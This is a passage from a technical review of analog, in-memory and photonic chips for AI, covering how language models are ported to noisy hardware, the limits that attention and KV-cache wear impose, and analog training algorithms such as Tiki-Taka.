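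*Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (Chen, Ambrogio and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a real chip for both the retraining and the drift correction. The chip ran ALBERT, a small language model for classifying text, on phase-change memory. The model's average accuracy on seven tasks was 1.8% below that of the floating-point version. Hardware-aware fine-tuning improved accuracy by 4.4%. Drift lowered accuracy by roughly 5% over 30 days, and recalibration reduced that loss to under 1%.

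### How much accuracy retraining recovers

Rasch and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the earlier period. They retrained eleven networks with 0.36 million to 108 million parameters and simulated running them on phase-change memory, with noise and drift calibrated to real devices. The table gives error rates in per cent for five of the networks.

| Network and task | Parameters | Floating point | Copied, after 1 hour | Retrained, after 1 hour | Retrained, after 1 year |
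|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, images | 11.7 million | 30.5 | 47.9 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| ResNet-50, images | 25.6 million | 23.9 | 32.5 | 24.8 | 27.2 |
| DenseNet-121, images | 8 million | 25.6 | 47.4 | 28.2 | 36.1 |
| RNN-T, speech | 57 million | 11.8 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 13.3 |
| LSTM, next word | 19.8 million | 72.9 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 73.0 |

To compare different tasks, the study measured each network's accuracy loss as a share of the gap between floating-point accuracy and random guessing. Five of the eleven retrained networks lost less than 1% on this scale after an hour, including the largest, the language model BERT. The worst lost 3.6%. Image classifiers were the least robust, and recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, were the most robust.

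The simulated products had an average error of about 15%, comparable to 4-bit rounding. When Rasch and colleagues increased one source of error at a time, noise in the inputs and outputs reduced accuracy far more than errors in the weights did. In some large image classifiers, accuracy also dropped noticeably when only 0.02% of the devices were stuck at maximum conductance, though designs with several devices per weight would be less affected.

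Language models with billions of parameters posed another difficulty because outsiders seldom have their training data. Büchel and colleagues had the original model generate 20 billion tokens of text, then trained the analog version to reproduce the original's probabilities for each next token. They did this for Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. Increasing the training text from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens helped considerably, but adding more did not.

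All the accuracy results come from simulations that used the programming noise of the Hermes chip. Phi-3-mini averaged 70.0% on nine benchmarks in 16-bit arithmetic and 62.0% when the simulation added noise to its weights. The retrained version averaged 66.2% with the noise and fixed 8-bit converters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored 79.9% without noise and 58.5% with it, and the retrained version scored 71.4% under the simulated conditions. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 45.5% to 35.7% with noise, and retraining raised it to 40.9%.

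The noisy analog model scores about as well as Phi-3-mini with 4-bit digital inference, though the comparison depends on the digital method, and it is still almost 4 percentage points below the original model. Phi-3-mini scored 65.7% after LLM-QAT, which retrains a model with 4-bit weights. It scored 67.6% with SpinQuant, which needs no retraining, when the input ranges were recomputed for every token, and 63.3% when the ranges were fixed. The main tests left out drift and read noise, which Büchel and colleagues examined separately on two benchmarks.

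Noise can affect a model's safety training as well as its accuracy. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of the harmful prompts in a standard test. After the simulation added noise, it refused an average of 73%, though the result varied a lot between noise samples. The retrained model refused 81% under the same noise.

### Porting without retraining

Büchel and colleagues considered hardware-aware training essential for accurate deployment, but they also called for a cheaper method that would avoid it. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, propose one. They change how a layer's numbers sit on the array without changing what the layer computes. For any fixed vector $\mu$ and any rotation matrices $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$, whose transposes are their inverses,

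$$Wx = R_{\text{out}}^{\top}\left(R_{\text{out}} W R_{\text{in}}^{\top}\right) R_{\text{in}}(x-\mu) + W\mu.$$

The array stores the matrix in the brackets. Digital circuits subtract $\mu$, the average input, and rotate the result before it enters the array. After the ADCs, they undo the output rotation and add $W\mu$, which engineers compute in advance. Subtracting the average keeps a constant out of the noisy analog computation. The rotations spread large values over many channels, which reduces outliers as clipping does, but without changing the function. For instance, an output of $(8,0,0,0)$ can become $(-4,4,4,4)$, so the ADC covers a range half as wide with steps half as large.

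Standard rotations from digital quantization can make analog errors worse. A plain Hadamard matrix, a common choice, turns an error of $(1,1,1,1)$ into $(2,0,0,0)$, so an error shared by all columns accumulates in one output. Karfakis and Gupta use a variant that leaves $(1,1,1,1)$ unchanged. They also rotate inputs only within each array, because a rotation across arrays would spread one large input into all of them, and each array's ADCs would need a wider range.

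The simulations covered both phase-change and resistive memory, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. On resistive memory with 6-bit ADCs, one day after programming, the average score of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 over four benchmarks fell from 74.4% to 27.0%. The transformed version scored 72.2%. In a reproduction of Büchel and colleagues' setting, Phi-3-mini scored 72.9% unmodified, 78.4% with the transformation and 79.7% after hardware-aware training. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.2-1B were 36.4%, 42.8% and 45.5%. Hardware-aware training is still better for small models, but the transformation came closer to floating-point accuracy as models grew, which is encouraging for frontier models. The transformation's extra digital work was less than 1% of all operations.

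For mixture-of-experts models, *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing* avoids retraining by dividing the model between digital and analog hardware. It keeps attention, the output layer and any experts that handle every token on a digital chip. It scores the remaining experts by multiplying the norms of the largest neurons in each of their matrices, and moves the highest-scoring ones to the digital chip too. The rest run on analog arrays. The method selects experts with large weights because programming noise grows with weight size, and experts for common tokens develop larger weights during training. In a simplified one-layer model, the paper proves that moving these experts to the digital chip lets the others tolerate more noise, by a factor proportional to $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the frequency of the rarer of two relevant tokens.

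The paper applied simulated noise to DeepSeekMoE (16 billion parameters) and OLMoE (7 billion). Its scoring rule preserved accuracy better than earlier ways of choosing experts. The modules that always stay digital hold only 5–6% of the parameters, but every token passes through them. In a model that uses a tenth of its parameters per token, as Nemotron 3 Ultra does, modules with 5% of the parameters would account for half of the arithmetic with weights. The energy savings would therefore be smaller than the parameter count suggests.

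### The digital compute that porting needs

Büchel and colleagues used 96 V100s, an old NVIDIA GPU, for about 230 hours to retrain Phi-3-mini and 90 hours to retrain Llama-3.2-1B. By the $6ND$ estimate, training Phi-3-mini's 3.8 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes $4.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. Generating the text and running the original model for comparison each add about $2ND$, for a total of $7.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. This count excludes the overhead of simulating noise and rounding, which made the matrix products about three times slower.

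If 20 billion tokens were also enough for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the same calculation with its 55 billion active parameters gives $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 0.17% of its pre-training compute. A large mixture-of-experts model might need more text, because each expert is trained on only part of it, but even ten times as much would take only 1.7%. Memory would be a bigger obstacle. Retraining requires storing master weights and optimizer state for the whole model, so it needs a digital cluster capable of training the model, although only for a short time. Low-rank adapters, the small added matrices that Li and colleagues train, reduce the memory needed.

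Karfakis and Gupta's method needs almost no digital compute, just a matrix transformation for each layer and some forward passes to set the ranges. If the method works on real chips as it does in simulation, anyone with a model's weights could port it to analog hardware without a training cluster.

### Models that have run on analog chips

The models that have run on physical analog chips are much smaller than the simulated ones, although the argument for compute rules assumes that this hardware will run frontier models. IBM Research reports that Hermes correctly classified 92.81% of the small images in the CIFAR-10 test. ALBERT has 7.1 million distinct weights, which Chen and colleagues stored in 28.3 million devices on one chip. The model reuses these weights in 12 layers, and without that reuse it would need about 85 million.

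In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) put a speech model with 45 million weights on more than 140 million devices across five chips, without additional hardware-aware retraining. The chips had no digital processing cores, so some of the auxiliary computation took place elsewhere. A frontier model with a trillion parameters would be about 22,000 times as large.

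*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 8-billion-parameter models on a cluster of 16 flash-based chips. The setup assigned the weight matrices of the transformer layers to the analog chips and everything else to digital ones. Llama-3-8B scored 74.8% on GSM8K digitally and 51.2% in this hybrid setup. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, fell from 70.2% to 62.8%. A conventional language model fixes each token once it is produced, so an early error affects everything that follows. A diffusion model starts from masked text and can leave doubtful positions open until it has filled in more of the context.

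These figures are weaker evidence than the ALBERT result. Feng and colleagues use an error model fitted to chip measurements throughout the hybrid procedure, and they warn that their deployment diagram does not show a complete model running on the chips. The loss of accuracy is also large. They put the hardware's effective error at about 15% of each weight, but provisionally estimate that Llama-3-8B can tolerate only 3% for a 2% relative loss. Both 8-billion-parameter models were public checkpoints, so hardware-aware training or rotations might narrow that gap, but nobody has yet demonstrated this on a chip with a model of that size.

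Simulation therefore supports the premise better than hardware does. In simulation, methods for porting a model seem adequate up to about 16 billion parameters, with a loss of a few percentage points, and they do not appear to get worse as models grow. But chips that can hold such models are lacking. *Physical Foundation Models* puts the capacity of existing programmable crossbar chips below 100 million parameters.

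### Weights fixed at manufacture

One way to increase capacity is to give up reprogramming. The start-up Taalas has built a digital chip, HC1, with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B hard-wired at the factory. According to *Physical Foundation Models*, its reported speed is about 10,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times that of GPUs running the same model, at about a tenth of the power. Because the chip is digital, its weights have no programming noise and do not drift, so the model needs no hardware-aware training. The chip still has to move the KV cache (the stored keys and values of earlier tokens), which changes with every conversation.

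A related proposal, the Hardwired-Neurons LPU, would encode weights in the routes of a chip's metal wires. Its designers predict about 1,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs, but they have not reported building the chip.

*Physical Foundation Models* proposes hard-wiring the whole forward pass into an analog material. In its main example, light travels through a block of glass, and variations in the glass's refractive index encode the parameters. Each parameter would take up roughly a cube one wavelength wide, so at a wavelength of one micrometre, a trillion parameters would fit into a cubic centimetre. Rough calculations in the paper suggest that devices with $10^{15}$ or even $10^{18}$ parameters are plausible. Nobody has made such a device at the scale of a language model. Manufacturing errors would be permanent, though the paper suggests that programmable electronics before or after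 the glass could compensate for some of them.

Fixed weights make sense only if a model stays useful long enough to repay the cost of making the chip. The paper suggests a new generation of chips about once a year, to match the release of new foundation models, and each generation would need a newly trained model. HC1 is so far the strongest evidence that specialised inference hardware can run a useful language model, but it is a digital chip, and its model is about 1/125 the size of a trillion-parameter one.

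## Transformer attention on hardware that holds weights in place

Fixed weights handle only part of a transformer's computation. Most of the rest is attention, which multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. *Physical Foundation Models* points out that even hard-wiring the weights does not remove this work. Designers usually run attention on digital circuits, and the computation required is small for short texts but large for long ones.

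### Both factors change

For each new token, a layer takes a vector $x$ and computes a query, a key and a value:

$$q = W_Q x, \qquad k = W_K x, \qquad v = W_V x.$$

These three matrices are ordinary weights, and a crossbar handles them well. The layer adds $k$ and $v$ to the KV cache and scores every cached token by how well its key matches the query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the output is an average of the cached values, weighted by those shares:

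$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. Take the query $(2,0)$, cached keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and cached values $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$. The scores are 1.41 and 0, the shares are 0.80 and 0.20, and the output is about $(8,2)$.

The scores and the output are both matrix-vector products, with the cached keys and values in place of weights. A crossbar could compute them if it stored the cache as conductances, but the cache grows with every token and differs for every conversation, so the chip would have to keep writing new conductances. Rearranging the algebra doesn't help. Leaving aside position encoding, the score is $x^{\top}(W_Q^{\top}W_K)\,x_i/\sqrt{d}$. A chip can store the matrix in brackets permanently and multiply it by one of the vectors, but it still has to multiply the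 result by the other vector, which also depends on the input.

### Cache size and write rate

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of size 128, so each token adds $2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 = 65{,}536$ numbers to the cache. Each conversation needs its own cache, even when users share the weights. A conversation of 8,192 tokens needs 537 million cached numbers, and one of 131,072 tokens, the model's maximum, needs 8.6 billion, which is more than the model's 8 billion weights.

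Suppose a chip runs this model at 10,000 tokens per second, roughly HC1's reported speed, and keeps the last 8,192 tokens by overwriting the oldest. Each cell then gets a new value every 0.82 seconds. The review *Multi-Level Neuromorphic Devices Built on Emerging Ferroic Materials* puts the endurance of resistive and phase-change memory at $10^6$ to $10^8$ writes. In continuous use, a cell that survives $10^6$ writes would last about 9.5 days, and one that survives $10^8$ would last about 2.6 years. Using repeated pulses to set each cell to the right conductance could shorten both lifetimes.

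Another review, *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)*, reports that the best resistive devices reach about $10^{12}$ writes. It still recommends SRAM or DRAM for transformer accelerators, because that endurance is too low once the cells that fail early are counted. In the example above, $10^{12}$ writes would last 26,000 years, so a typical cell of that quality would last long enough. But a chip with room for only one layer's cache would have to reload its cells 32 times per token, or 320,000 times a second, and would reach $10^{12}$ writes in 36 days.

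*Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) also objects that non-volatile memories are too slow and use too much energy to hold the cache. Wear seems the stronger objection, at least when the hardware serves one user. At 100 picojoules per cell, writing 65,536 values per token takes 6.6 microjoules, or only 0.07 watts at 10,000 tokens per second. Even ten times that power would be acceptable.

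### Digital attention and hybrid chips

The simplest remedy is to keep attention digital, as most of the systems for porting models do. Digital circuits can still save energy by computing inside SRAM. *A Digital SRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory Macro for Weight-Stationary Dynamic Matrix Multiplication* (2025) describes a small unit that computes attention scores at 34.1 trillion operations per second per watt. In the paper's comparison of seven designs, the only analog one was the least efficient, at 19.38 trillion. These figures exclude access to memory outside the chip, which uses a lot of energy when the cache is too big to fit on the chip.

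Hybrid chips use analog arithmetic to select which tokens to process precisely. *Sparse Attention Acceleration with Synergistic In-Memory Pruning and On-Chip Recomputation* (Yazdanbakhsh, Moradifirouzabadi and colleagues, 2022) proposes computing rough scores in resistive crossbars, dropping the low ones and recomputing the others digitally. It estimates a 19.6-fold energy saving with an average accuracy loss of 0.36%. The design still writes keys into resistive cells, so the cells still wear.

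*An Analog and Digital Hybrid Attention Accelerator for Transformers* (Moradifirouzabadi, Dodla and Kang, 2024) describes a chip that works on the same principle but stores charge instead. Its analog core discards 75% of tokens on average, and a digital processor computes exact results for the rest. The measured peak efficiency was 14.8 trillion operations per second per watt for the analog core but 1.65 for the whole chip, about a ninth as much, so figures for an analog core alone can overstate a chip's efficiency. In a context of 131,072 tokens, discarding 75% would still leave about 33,000 to process precisely.

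### Gain cells

Leroux and colleagues go further, doing nearly all of attention in analog. Their design stores the cache in *gain cells*, each of which holds a value as the voltage on a capacitor. A separate set of transistors turns that voltage into a current, so unlike in DRAM, reading a cell does not empty it. The cells can be written quickly and many times, but their charge leaks away.

For each attention head, one group of arrays holds the keys and another holds the values. A new token goes through the hardware as follows:

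1. Converters write its key and value into the arrays over the oldest entries, using 10-nanosecond pulses and 8 voltage levels (3 bits).
2. The query enters the key arrays as pulses of up to 15 nanoseconds, with 16 possible lengths. The currents add up to the scores.
3. A circuit on each output collects the charge and emits a pulse whose length grows with the score, up to a maximum. Negative scores produce no pulse.
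4. These pulses go straight into the value arrays, and counters digitise the final result to 32 levels.

Step 3 avoids an ADC between the two products. It also replaces softmax, which would need a sum over all cached tokens and therefore wires across the whole design. The resulting model computes something different from the original, so engineers cannot simply load existing weights.

Leroux and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, under most of the hardware's constraints, and then adjusted it to the cells' nonlinear response. It averaged 41.8% on six tasks, compared with 43.0% for the public GPT-2. At 1.5 billion parameters, the hardware version scored 51.7% and the public model 55.1%. Conventional software models trained from scratch in the same setup scored 41.5% at the smaller size and 50.2% at the larger, so the gaps probably come more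 from training than from the hardware. The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and each hardware version needed digital training to adapt to the circuit.

In the circuit simulations, the attention step takes 65 nanoseconds and 6.1 nanojoules per token per head, with about 4 nanojoules going to digital control and routing. Nobody has built the full design. For attention alone, the paper estimates 100 times the speed and one 70,000th of the energy of an NVIDIA H100. That comparison is based on processing one token of a 12-head model, which is far too small a job to keep an H100 busy, so a data-centre GPU serving many users would compare much better.

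Leakage is a bigger problem than the paper's simulation suggests. In ordinary silicon, a gain cell loses 63% of its stored signal in 5 milliseconds. The simulation allowed 65 nanoseconds per layer, which covers only attention, so a window of 1,024 tokens passed in 0.8 milliseconds and the oldest entry kept 85% of its signal. At 10,000 tokens per second, a cell would lose 63% of its signal after only 50 tokens. Leroux and colleagues point to cells made with oxide transistors, which hold charge about a thousand times longer. With those cells at that speed, the oldest of 8,192 tokens would again keep about 85%, but the oldest of 131,072 would keep only 7% unless the chip refreshed it. If the user paused for a minute, the entire cache would fade, and the system would have to restore it from a digital copy or compute it again.

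Chip area also limits context length. In the paper's layout, an attention head with 131,072 stored values occupies 0.5 square millimetres. At that density, storing 8,192 tokens of context for Llama 3.1 8B would need about 2,000 square millimetres, more than twice the area of the largest chip that manufacturers can print in one piece. Stacking 12 layers of oxide cells might reduce this to about 13 square millimetres by the paper's estimates, which leave out the digital control circuits.

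### Protecting the tokens that matter most

*Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the first few cached tokens and the most recent ones are the most sensitive to analog noise. Softmax attention shares must add up to one, so when no earlier token is relevant, models tend to put the excess on the first token. Noise in that token's key therefore disturbs attention throughout the text. Recent tokens matter because they carry the local context.

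The proposed system keeps the first 8 tokens and the latest 120 in digital memory and puts the rest in analog arrays. Tokens that leave the recent window stay in a digital buffer until there are enough to write to the arrays as a batch. A single softmax still covers all tokens, so the method discards no tokens.

In simulations with noise fitted to measurements of hundreds of chips, an unprotected analog cache raised the average perplexity of nine models from 11.06 to 33.91. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, and lower is better. Protecting the cache reduced the average to 11.95. Without protection, perplexity rose most in small models. It went from 12.35 to 80.98 for Qwen3-0.6B, but only from 6.87 to 11.20 for Qwen3-32B. With protection, the two models scored 14.92 and 7.38. At a noise level that corresponds to a chip at 100°C, protection also raised accuracy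 on GSM8K from 42.7% to 80.2%, while using an estimated 3% more energy.

This is good evidence that a noisy cache need not ruin a model, but it doesn't settle whether the cells would last. Feng, Zhou and colleagues think resistive and phase-change memory can be written repeatedly with reasonable energy use. The arithmetic above supports them on energy, but wear depends on how many cells the chip has. The number of cells matters in their longest test, at 512,000 tokens. The protected model stayed within 0.46 of the clean perplexity, but its cache took up about 32 gigabytes, and the design streams it in blocks from conventional memory. Streaming the whole cache for each token at 100 tokens per second would require that memory to deliver 3.2 terabytes a second, which is the traffic in-memory computing exists to avoid. Loading blocks into analog cells for every token would also wear the cells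 out much faster than keeping the cache in place.

### Reloading weights in photonic chips

Photonic chips that set their weights with heaters or electro-optic modulators suffer little from this kind of wear, but reloading takes time and energy. A heater typically settles in about 10 microseconds, while a fast modulator switches in well under a nanosecond. If a heater-tuned chip can multiply one vector per nanosecond, it has to send 10,000 vectors through each set of weights to spend half its time computing. When Llama 3.1 8B generates text for one user, four query heads share each set of keys, so the chip would compute for 4 nanoseconds after every 10 microseconds of loading. Processing a prompt suits these chips much better, because the model handles many tokens together and thousands of queries can use the same keys.

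When modulators are fast, the electronics that feed them become the bottleneck. Jacobs reports in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power* that the start-up Neurophos plans an optical core of 1,000 by 1,000 elements running at 56 gigahertz. At 4 bits per weight, a full set of weights takes up 0.5 megabytes. Replacing the full set every cycle would require moving 28,000 terabytes per second, more than a thousand times what a GPU's memory delivers.

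Each new weight also has to pass through a digital-to-analog converter. Multiplying a vector by a fixed 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix takes 1,000 input conversions and 1,000 output conversions for a million multiplications. If the weights are new, it takes another million conversions, one per multiplication. Light then saves energy only if setting a modulator uses less energy than a digital multiplication. Jacobs reports that conversion between electronics and light already accounts for most of the Neurophos chip's energy use, and that the company expects to start with prompt processing. All of Neurophos's performance figures are projections. According to Jon Peddie Research, the German company Q.ANT also depends on electronic memory, with a processor that keeps weights, inputs and outputs in external DRAM.

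Q.ANT has tried replacing part of attention with an operation that never changes. In November 2026 it showed a language model running on its photonic processor and an AMD GPU, with an optical Fourier transform in place of one of the expensive parts of attention. The transform combines $N$ positions as

$$X_m = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i mn/N}.$$

The coefficients depend only on position, so designers can build them into the chip. But a fixed mixture cannot select earlier tokens by their content, as attention does by comparing queries with keys, so other parts of the model have to make that selection. The news site ixbt.com notes in *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* that Q.ANT gave no comparative figures for speed or energy, so the demonstration shows only that the combination works. Q.ANT has also begun a pilot in the data centres of the cloud provider IONOS. It estimates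 that adding photonic processors to conventional ones cuts energy use four- to fivefold, but *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026) reports that the estimate comes from simulation and that the company's founder says hardware has yet to confirm it.

### How much stays digital in long contexts

For one new token, Llama 3.1 8B performs about 16 billion operations with its weights and 524,288 operations per cached token in attention. The last column of the table assumes that analog hardware computes all the weight products without using energy, that attention stays digital, and that every digital operation uses the same energy.

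| Tokens in cache | Cached values | Attention relative to weight operations | Largest possible energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 67 million | 3% | 31-fold |
| 8,192 | 537 million | 27% | 4.7-fold |
| 32,768 | 2.1 billion | 107% | 1.9-fold |
| 131,072 | 8.6 billion | 430% | 1.2-fold |

Energy per operation varies, because moving data often takes more energy than arithmetic. If energy depended only on the number of weights and cached values read, the limit for a single user at 131,072 tokens would be 1.9-fold instead of 1.2-fold. With many users the limit would be lower, because a GPU can read each weight once for a whole batch of users but has to read each user's cache separately.

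Analog and photonic hardware could therefore still run frontier models, but attention restricts it to hybrid machines, and to modest savings where contexts are long. Long contexts are becoming normal. Feng, Zhou and colleagues put the largest context windows at about 10,000 tokens in 2023 and over 10 million in 2026. Changes to the models could relax the limit. Some models compress the cache or attend only to a recent window, and others replace attention with methods whose resource use grows more slowly with context length, though Leroux and colleagues note that transformers still train more stably at scale than alternatives such as Mamba.

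On present evidence, the analog part will handle the fixed matrices, while the master copy of the cache, the softmax and most of the products between queries, keys and values will stay digital. The digital part has to multiply two changing matrices and rewrite its memory quickly. Computing gradients and updating weights during training require the same two abilities, so a hybrid machine that handles long contexts well is closer to a training machine than a crossbar alone is.

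## Updating weights in resistive and phase-change memory

In principle, a crossbar can update all its weights at once, but real cells respond unevenly to upward and downward pulses, and they wear out. Better algorithms can compensate for most of the uneven response, at least in simulation, but wear depends mainly on the material.

### An outer product made of pulses

Gokmen and Vlasov (2016), in *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices*, proposed the random-pulse update described earlier, which most later work builds on. Each row receives more pulses for a larger input $x_i$, and each column for a larger error $\delta_j$. One pulse carries only half the voltage that a device needs to change its conductance, so it takes two coinciding pulses to change it. Over $B$ pulse slots, the expected size of the change is

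$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta w_{ij}] = B\,\Delta w_{\min}\,C^2\,x_i\,\delta_j,$$

where $\Delta w_{\min}$ is the change from one coincidence and $C$ scales the pulse probabilities. The product $B\,\Delta w_{\min}\,C^2$ acts as the learning rate. The polarity of the pulses sets the direction, and the array makes its upward and downward changes in separate passes.

With 10 slots, a step of 0.001 and $C = 1$, the pulses for an input of 0.5 and an error of 0.2 coincide once on average, which moves the weight by 0.001. A particular update may produce no coincidences or three, but in simulation 10 slots were enough to match ordinary gradient descent. The scheme needs a device that barely changes at half the voltage. Training failed when a half-voltage pulse had half the effect of a full one, and worked when it had less than a tenth.

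Updating weights inside the array is attractive because it would be fast, though all the times given here are design projections. Gokmen and Vlasov estimate that, with one-nanosecond pulses, an array of 4,096 by 4,096 devices would update all 16.8 million weights in 20 nanoseconds, or 839 trillion updates per second. A digital processor would have to compute and write 16.8 million separate changes. The forward and backward products would take 80 nanoseconds each, so a complete training step on one example would take 180 nanoseconds. If every layer had its own arrays and worked on successive tokens in a pipeline, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 31 days.

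The array applies one outer product at a time instead of averaging over a batch, so it writes after every token, which greatly affects wear.

### What training demands of a device

Each pulse changes a device's conductance by a step. The device is nonlinear if the size of the step depends on its present conductance, and asymmetric if upward and downward steps differ in size at the same conductance. A device saturates as it nears the end of its range, meaning that further pulses in the same direction have less and less effect. Devices on the same chip also vary, and a single device responds differently to identical pulses.

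To find out how imperfect the updates can be before accuracy suffers, Gokmen and Vlasov simulated training a network with about 235,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. Its error rate was 2.0% with ideal updates. They then worsened one property at a time and noted the value at which the error rate rose by 0.3 percentage points.

| Property | Limit |
|---|---|
| Step size, in units of weight | At most 0.01 |
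| Range of weights | At least −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Random variation from pulse to pulse | 150% of the average step |
| Variation in step size between devices | 110% of the average step |
| Variation in the ends of the range between devices | 80% |
| Asymmetry common to all devices | 5% |
| Variation in asymmetry between devices | 6% |
| Noise in the forward and backward products | Standard deviation of 0.1 |

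The paper's often-quoted requirement of 600 states is the range of 0.6 divided by the step of 0.001 used in the range test. A step ten times as large passed its own test, so 600 is not a sharp limit.

Training tolerates random errors well. *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) puts the pulse noise of real devices at roughly 5% to 100% of the step, within the limit of 150%. Nonlinearity alone also does fairly little harm. In Gokmen and Vlasov's simulations, the step could vary about tenfold over the range, as long as upward and downward steps were equal at each point.

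Asymmetry is much harder to tolerate. If all devices have the same asymmetry, circuits at the edge of the array can compensate by adjusting the pulses. They cannot if the asymmetry differs between devices, because all the devices on a row share the same pulses, and correcting them one by one would lose the speed of parallel updates. The limits are also stricter when the defects occur together. With every property at its individual limit, the error rate rose to 5.0%. Keeping it near 2.3% required asymmetry to vary by no more than 2% between devices, with no asymmetry common to all of them.

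The backward product was more sensitive to noise than the forward product. Noise in the forward product alone could be six times as large before it did the same harm. An array that is good enough for inference may therefore be too noisy to compute gradients, even without counting errors from weight updates.

### Why gradient descent settles at the wrong point

A simple model of an asymmetric device shows what goes wrong. If $W$ is the present weight, $D$ the intended change and $t$ the limit of the device's range in either direction, the new weight is

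$$W' = W + D - \frac{|D|\,W}{t}.$$

At $W = 0.5$ and $t = 1$, an intended increase of 0.001 raises the weight by 0.0005, while an intended decrease of 0.001 lowers it by 0.0015. Near $W = 1$, upward pulses barely change the weight. The two steps are equal only at $W = 0$, which is called the device's symmetric point.

Suppose there is no gradient at all, just noise that asks for +0.001 half the time and −0.001 the other half. A digital weight would wander around 0.5. On this device, each update multiplies the expected weight by 0.999, and after 1,000 updates

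$$0.5 \times 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.18,$$

give or take 0.02. Smaller updates don't help. Two thousand changes of 0.0005 have the same result, because the decay depends on the total distance that the pulses were meant to move the weight, regardless of direction.

Gradient descent always has such noise, because different training examples pull a weight in different directions even when it is at its best value. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-0.5)^2$, whose best weight is 0.5, and each measured gradient is off by +1 or −1 at random. The true gradient pulls the weight up in proportion to $0.5 - w$, and the asymmetry pulls it down in proportion to $w$, so the weight settles at 0.25. With noise of ±0.2, it settles at 0.42. Lowering the learning rate doesn't change where the weight settles, because it scales both pulls equally.

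The same result follows from adding a penalty to the loss. For this device, Wu and colleagues show that analog gradient descent on a single weight in effect minimises

$$f(w) + \frac{\Sigma}{2t}\,w^2,$$

where $f$ is the intended loss and $\Sigma$ the average size of the gradient noise. Engineers often add a penalty like this on purpose to keep weights small, but here the noise and the device set its strength. Devices also differ in their symmetric points. Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training*, point out that random updates with an average of zero therefore push each device towards a different conductance, which scrambles the weights as well as shrinking them.

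Wu, Rasch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing*, proved that the error is permanent. After $K$ updates with gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared gradient, which would be zero at an optimum, is at most

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{K}}\;\frac{1}{1-W_{\max}^2/t^2}\right) + 4\sigma^2 S_K.$$

Here $W_{\max}$ bounds the size of the weights, and $S_K$ is the average of $r^2/(1-r^2)$ over the run, where $r$ is the largest weight as a fraction of $t$. The first term shrinks as training goes on, as in digital training, but the second remains. They also constructed a problem on which the remaining error is this large, so a better analysis of the same algorithm would not remove it. In a simulated least-squares problem, they started with a learning rate of 0.2 and halved it repeatedly, and the digital error kept falling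 but the analog error did not.

The formula suggests that keeping the weights small compared with the range would reduce the asymmetry. $S_K$ is about 0.33 if the largest weight uses half the range, and about 0.01 if it uses a tenth. But using a tenth of the range would leave a device with 600 states only 60 for the weights, so the steps would be coarse relative to the weights.

### Tiki-Taka

Gokmen and Haensch (2019), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, found a way to put the decay to use. Their algorithm, Tiki-Taka, is named after a style of football with constant short passes, and it passes information between two arrays. A main array $C$ holds the lasting weights, an auxiliary array $A$ collects gradients, and the network computes with $\gamma A + C$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed factor that may be zero. Training runs as follows:

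1. The arrays compute the forward and backward products as usual.
2. Coincident pulses add the outer product to $A$ only.
3. After a set number of examples, the chip reads one column of $A$ and adds a small multiple of it to the same column of $C$. The next transfer uses the next column.

Noise in the gradients keeps pulling $A$ back to zero, while a consistent gradient pushes it away from zero. $A$ therefore holds a fading average of recent gradients, with the right sign even if the size is too small. Once $C$ reaches a good set of weights, the gradients average to zero, $A$ returns to zero and the transfers stop. $C$ is asymmetric too, but it changes so seldom that its decay does little damage.

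This works only if the circuit reads each device's symmetric point as zero. To do this, engineers send alternating upward and downward pulses until every device in $A$ settles where its upward and downward steps are equal. They copy the resulting conductances to a second set of devices and subtract the copied values from every later reading. In Gokmen and Haensch's simulations, errors in this copy did no harm up to a standard deviation of 0.01 on a weight range of 1.2, which is a tight tolerance for analog memory. Rasch and colleagues found that reference errors of a few per cent badly hurt a later version of the algorithm. They developed a variant that tolerates errors of up to about 25% by keeping part of its state in digital storage.

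Gokmen and Haensch tested strongly asymmetric devices with realistic variation. All the results below are simulated error rates on handwritten digits.

| Network | Floating point | Analog gradient descent | Tiki-Taka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2.0% | About 15% | About 2% |
| Convolutional | 0.8% | About 8% | 1.0% |

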